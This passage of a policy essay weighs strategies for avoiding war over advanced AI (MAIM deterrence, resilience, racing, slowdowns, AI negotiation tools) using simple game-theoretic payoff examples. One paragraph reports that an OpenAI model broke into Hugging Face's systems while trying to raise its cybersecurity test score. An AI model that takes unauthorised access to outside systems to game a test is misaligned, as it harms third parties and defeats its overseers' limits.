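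Deterrence by sabotage also needs good intelligence. In the earlier example about inspections, B kept its word only if the chance of being caught and stopped was above five sixths, or about 83 per cent. With the same payoffs, A now has to notice B's bid in time and then sabotage it successfully. If A has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, the chance of stopping B is 81 per cent, so B goes ahead. If a failed bid also led to a war that left B with nothing, a chance of being stopped of just over one half would deter B, but the threat would be stronger only because sabotage was more likely to end in war.

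Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the idea soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later summarised their main objections. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know reliably how close the other was to superintelligence, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence first could also prevent the attack. They warned that the result might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

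A defender of MAIM could answer that A doesn't need to hit hundreds of sites if B trains its most powerful model at only a few, and that nuclear deterrence has worked without perfectly clear red lines. These replies are reasonable for a large, visible project, but much weaker if B spreads its training across many places or needs only a few weeks to pull ahead.

MAIM also conflicts with one promise that governments might make, because A cannot promise never to attack B's AI programme while threatening to attack it. But A could promise not to attack as long as B stays within an agreed limit on computing power and lets inspectors check. Sabotage would then be a penalty for breaking a specific agreement, and B would know how to avoid it.

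### Surviving AI instead of winning or stopping it

Mazarr prefers a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, which combines the pledge not to preempt a rival's AI progress with better intelligence about that progress and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Its most important part is resilience. The United States would disperse and defend its AI facilities, and prepare its power grids, hospitals and public to keep going through attacks and accidents.

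He thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Peace lasted because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so striking first was futile. Under MAIM, both sides would have to stay ready to strike first.

The strategy depends on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and at different times in different fields. He expects a series of separate dangers, such as an engineered disease or an attack on infrastructure, which neither country could prevent by bombing the other's data centres. He accepts that leaders might behave differently if they believed a single threshold would decide who won.

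Frelinger and Mueller also emphasise resilience. Their AGI Rideout strategy aims for the United States to avoid disaster however AGI arrives, rather than to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI weapons. An anonymous review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes proposals for a new agency to respond to such weapons and an intelligence centre to watch for them. It also objects that self-improving AI might advance too fast for anyone to ride out.

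Suppose it takes nine months to counter a new weapon. If a rival produces one every two years, the United States is exposed less than half the time. If AI makes the rival's weapons programme ten times faster, a new weapon appears about every ten weeks and the defence never catches up, unless AI speeds up the defence as well. The Rideout strategy is therefore much more convincing if both sides have similar AI.

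Resilience would still be useful if takeoff were slow or never happened. Jackson, writing for RAND in 2026, argues that it could even be a competitive advantage if AI accidents are common. A country that recovers quickly may be able to keep using AI when a more fragile rival has to stop.

Resilience also lowers the trust that peace requires. In the earlier example, A needed to be at least 80 per cent sure that B would keep its word. If better defences meant that A would still have 20 after a betrayal, A would need to be only 67 per cent sure.

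### Trying to win the race

The most careful advocates of racing see a lead as a way to buy time. IFP, an American think tank, wants to extend the US lead in AI to give the country more time and bargaining power to manage the automation of AI research. It recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against rivals who train models on the outputs of American ones. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* combines a longer lead with transparency, verification, resilience and diplomacy.

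A country with a 12-month lead could spend six months making a dangerous system safer and still be ahead, but a country with a three-month lead couldn't. If a country's rival would use superintelligence to dominate everyone, keeping the lead may also look like the only responsible choice.

However, a longer lead gives the rival more to fear and more reason for sabotage, as Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing implies. A country that extends its lead to gain time may therefore lose some of that time to an attack or a crisis.

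The leading country can more easily combine its lead with commitments if it trades part of that lead away. It could offer its rival computing power or a veto while the rival still doubts that it can catch up. But tighter chip controls make this offer harder to believe, so the leading country would have to say what its rival could do to get them lifted.

### Where the measures clash

A government cannot adopt every policy that looks sensible, because some of the policies Mueller categorizes conflict with each other. Mueller notes, for example, that a country cannot fully protect its AI and also leave it vulnerable to reassure its rivals.

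In an earlier example, launching a cyberattack reduced A's payoff by 2, had a 50 per cent chance of working and was worth trying once d, A's estimate of the chance that it would lose everything, passed 0.08. If hardening data centres cuts the chance of success to 10 per cent, A attacks only when d is above 0.4, so it would now hold back at a d of 0.3. But if the hardening leads A to conclude that nobody can stop B any more, d might rise to 0.5, and A would attack despite the worse odds. A might also attack before the hardening is finished.

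Deliberately leaving data centres exposed might not make the American AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China, because the industry is large and has many spare parts. Private companies own most of it and would probably object.

| Measure | Protection | Threats | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden and disperse data centres | Better | Little change | Worse, if rivals relied on being able to stop the project |
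| Publish details of AI progress and facilities | Worse, if they help an attacker choose targets | Little change | Better, unless they reveal a frightening lead |
| Share advanced AI with a rival | Worse, if the rival uses it to attack | Little change | Better |
| Build weapons to disable a rival's AI | Better, if they work | Better | Worse |
| Get better at tracing attacks | Better | Better | Slightly better, because innocent states face less risk of blame |
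| Strengthen hospitals, power grids and vaccine production | Better | Little change | Little change |
| Hold talks on accidents and terrorism | Slightly better | Little change | Better |

The last three measures look like good places to start because they support at least one aim without doing much harm to the others. Mueller particularly favours tracing attacks, which makes the threat of punishment more believable without adding much offensive power. Mueller also suggests having experts play the attacker to find weaknesses, and urges the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. The US government has only limited control over how that potential is described, because AI companies get more attention and want to attract investors.

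Governments can more easily combine openness with security if they choose carefully what to reveal. For example, inspectors could confirm how many chips a site contains without publishing its floor plan or software weaknesses.

### What makes cooperation last

In the earlier example based on the model by Abraham and colleagues, both countries accelerated when the shared loss from neglecting safety was only 10. Each could expect a payoff of 60 if neither accelerated, 50 if both did, and 70 if it accelerated alone.

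Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, instead of just once. Each can then threaten to accelerate forever if the other accelerates once. Suppose AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each round. A country that cheats has a 20 per cent chance of getting 70 before its rival responds, and otherwise expects 50. Cheating is worth 54 on average, less than the 60 from continuing to cooperate, so the agreement holds. If the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 60 per cent, cheating is worth 62 and the agreement fails.

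More generally, let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a round, G the expected gain from accelerating alone before counting the shared cost, and c that shared cost. Let e be any extra income a country earns by accelerating alone for one round. If both countries earn the same in the meantime whether they race or hold back together, cooperation lasts when

hG + (1 − h)e < c.

In the example, G is 20 and c is 10, so with no extra income, cooperation lasts as long as h is below one half. If h is 20 per cent, an extra income of 8 is enough to end cooperation. An agreement could therefore work well for years and then collapse as AGI came close or racing became more profitable.

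Inspections have to be quick as well as accurate, because slow detection can also break the agreement. If AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each round and the rival takes four rounds to notice cheating, the cheater has a 59 per cent chance of getting AGI-era payoffs before the rival responds. Cheating is then worth about 62.

In this model, education and commitments can support each other. If leaders learn that the shared cost is higher than they thought, c goes up. If the winner also promises to give 20 to the other side, being first is worth 80 instead of 100, and being second is worth 40 instead of 20. That halves G to 10, and with no extra income, cooperation lasts however close AGI is. The promise still has to be believable, and the model doesn't explain why a winner would keep it.

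The model has other important limits. It treats the two countries as equals and has acceleration change which one gets AGI first, but not when AGI arrives. A real race would probably make AGI arrive sooner. Abraham and colleagues also note that cooperation might be easier if the second country could learn from the first's mistakes.

Root gives countries the option of sabotage, and his results are more pessimistic. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in the basic version both countries do better to sabotage whatever the other does. These invented payoffs have the same structure:

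| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 50 | 20 |
| **Sabotage** | 60 | 30 |

Both end up with 30, although they could have had 50. Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike all make matters worse. Repetition helps in Abraham and colleagues' model but not in Root's, possibly because a country weakened by sabotage may be unable to punish its rival later, whereas a country that has only fallen behind can still speed up.

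Shared dangers can change the result, as Root also finds. In the invented example, suppose sabotage by either side makes a disaster more likely and so lowers each country's payoff by 15. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 45, less than the 50 from cooperating. Mutual sabotage is still stable, though, because a country that cooperates alone gets 5 instead of 15. To cooperate, leaders would need to understand the danger and expect their rival to act on it.

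### Slowing AI down

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would reduce the risk of war, but is much less sure about a temporary pause. The example of A and B shows why a slowdown could help. B's position improved by 60 in one step, while peace saved only 20, so no deal would hold. If the same shift took four years at 15 a year, the two states could adjust their deal a little each year and both would still prefer peace.

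Now suppose they pause for two years while nowhere near an agreement. Companies keep buying chips and working on new ideas, so when the pause ends, the whole shift takes only two years, at 30 a year. The pause has delayed the danger but made it worse, and secret work during the pause would make it worse still. Cotton-Barratt thinks a pause could help if it came at the right time and leaders used it to reach a common understanding of the situation. An agreement drafted in advance would make that much more likely.

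Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would work, because armed forces want many of the abilities that would trigger it and no country could be sure that the others had stopped. This objection is strong against a pause based on trust but weaker against a slowdown that limits computing power, which inspectors could learn to check.

It also matters who slows down. If B is ahead and only B slows, the gap shrinks and A has less to fear, whereas the gap grows if only A slows. A leader might therefore reduce the risk of war by slowing down alone, at least until its rival is about to overtake it.

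The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would do this by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. The group's original plan put international coordination before serious domestic rules, but its *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with domestic rules. That would be quicker and could show China that the United States was serious, though other countries might use the time to catch up.

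AI companies face a similar problem among themselves. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such decisions were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. Companies would also have to use the extra time to put serious safeguards in place.

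A short delay by a single company might do little to slow AI overall. Suppose a company puts off training its next model by six weeks but continues its smaller-scale research, and this postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. It would take ten such delays to gain a month.

Six weeks of work on security could still be valuable, and other companies might follow. But a delay of a few days would barely change how fast power shifts between countries. Such a delay would help prevent war mainly if it led to a slowdown that included other companies and, eventually, China.

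Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, which would require the leading companies to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that Anthropic really wants to slow down. Rival governments may be at least as sceptical until they can verify a slowdown themselves.

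### AI tools for reasoning and negotiation

Cotton-Barratt also wants to speed up AI applications that make war less likely, and tentatively thinks the most promising are tools for inspecting arms, negotiating agreements and holding leaders to account. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI forecasts could help leaders in a crisis.

A negotiating program could find deals that secretive governments miss. Suppose government A values a veto over dangerous AI at 40 and a share of revenue at 10, while government B values them at 10 and 40. If they split both equally, each gets 25. If A takes the veto and B takes the revenue, each gets 40. Each may be unwilling to reveal its priorities for fear that the other will demand more in return, but both could enter them privately into the program, which would propose the trade. They would still be tempted to lie, so the program would work best where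 each side gained a lot from honesty.

Similar tools could also do harm if governments used AI propaganda to stir up national pride, or AI spies to steal a rival's models. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes such theft from espionage that only reveals a rival's progress and might correct a dangerous misunderstanding.

Timing is the main difficulty. Suppose the danger begins three years before leaders trust these tools, and the chance of war is 5 per cent a year until then. Even if the tools then removed the risk completely, which is optimistic, the chance of war over those three years would be about 14 per cent. Getting the tools ready a year earlier would cut it to just under 10 per cent. A general slowdown of AI might delay the tools too, so a slowdown would help most if it limited the most dangerous systems but not work on the tools.

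Leaders would also need practice with the tools before a crisis. A government that first uses an AI adviser on the day its rival announces a breakthrough has no good way to tell whether the adviser's advice is reliable.

### Which mix to choose

The leading state should put more effort into reassurance, because its strength frightens others. The trailing state needs more protection, and its efforts to protect itself are less likely to frighten anyone. Both should prepare for a faster takeoff than they expect, since most of the measures below take longer to set up than a very fast takeoff would allow. The table gives a rough judgement of what each state should emphasise.

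| How long the main shift in power takes | State that leads | State that trails |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow: about ten years** | Negotiate a share of power while the gap is small. Develop inspections, and build resilience openly. Keep only as much of a lead as safety requires. | Invest in AI and resilience. Offer not to attack in return for continuing benefits. Test new AI tools in ordinary diplomacy. |
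| **Fast: one to three years** | Slow the most advanced training, and use the time to finish an agreement. Hand over some computing power or control now instead of promising it for later. Explain any hardening of data centres before it starts. | Make nuclear forces harder to destroy. Ask for inspections and assets that the leader can't easily take back. Link any threat of sabotage to a clear breach of an agreement. |
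| **Very fast: weeks or months** | Stop the most advanced training and invite checks at once. Use agreements and crisis channels that already exist. Don't try to turn the lead into a monopoly. | Protect the ability to retaliate, without moving to launch on warning. Call for an immediate joint halt. Treat sabotage as a last resort, because there may be no time to control what follows. |
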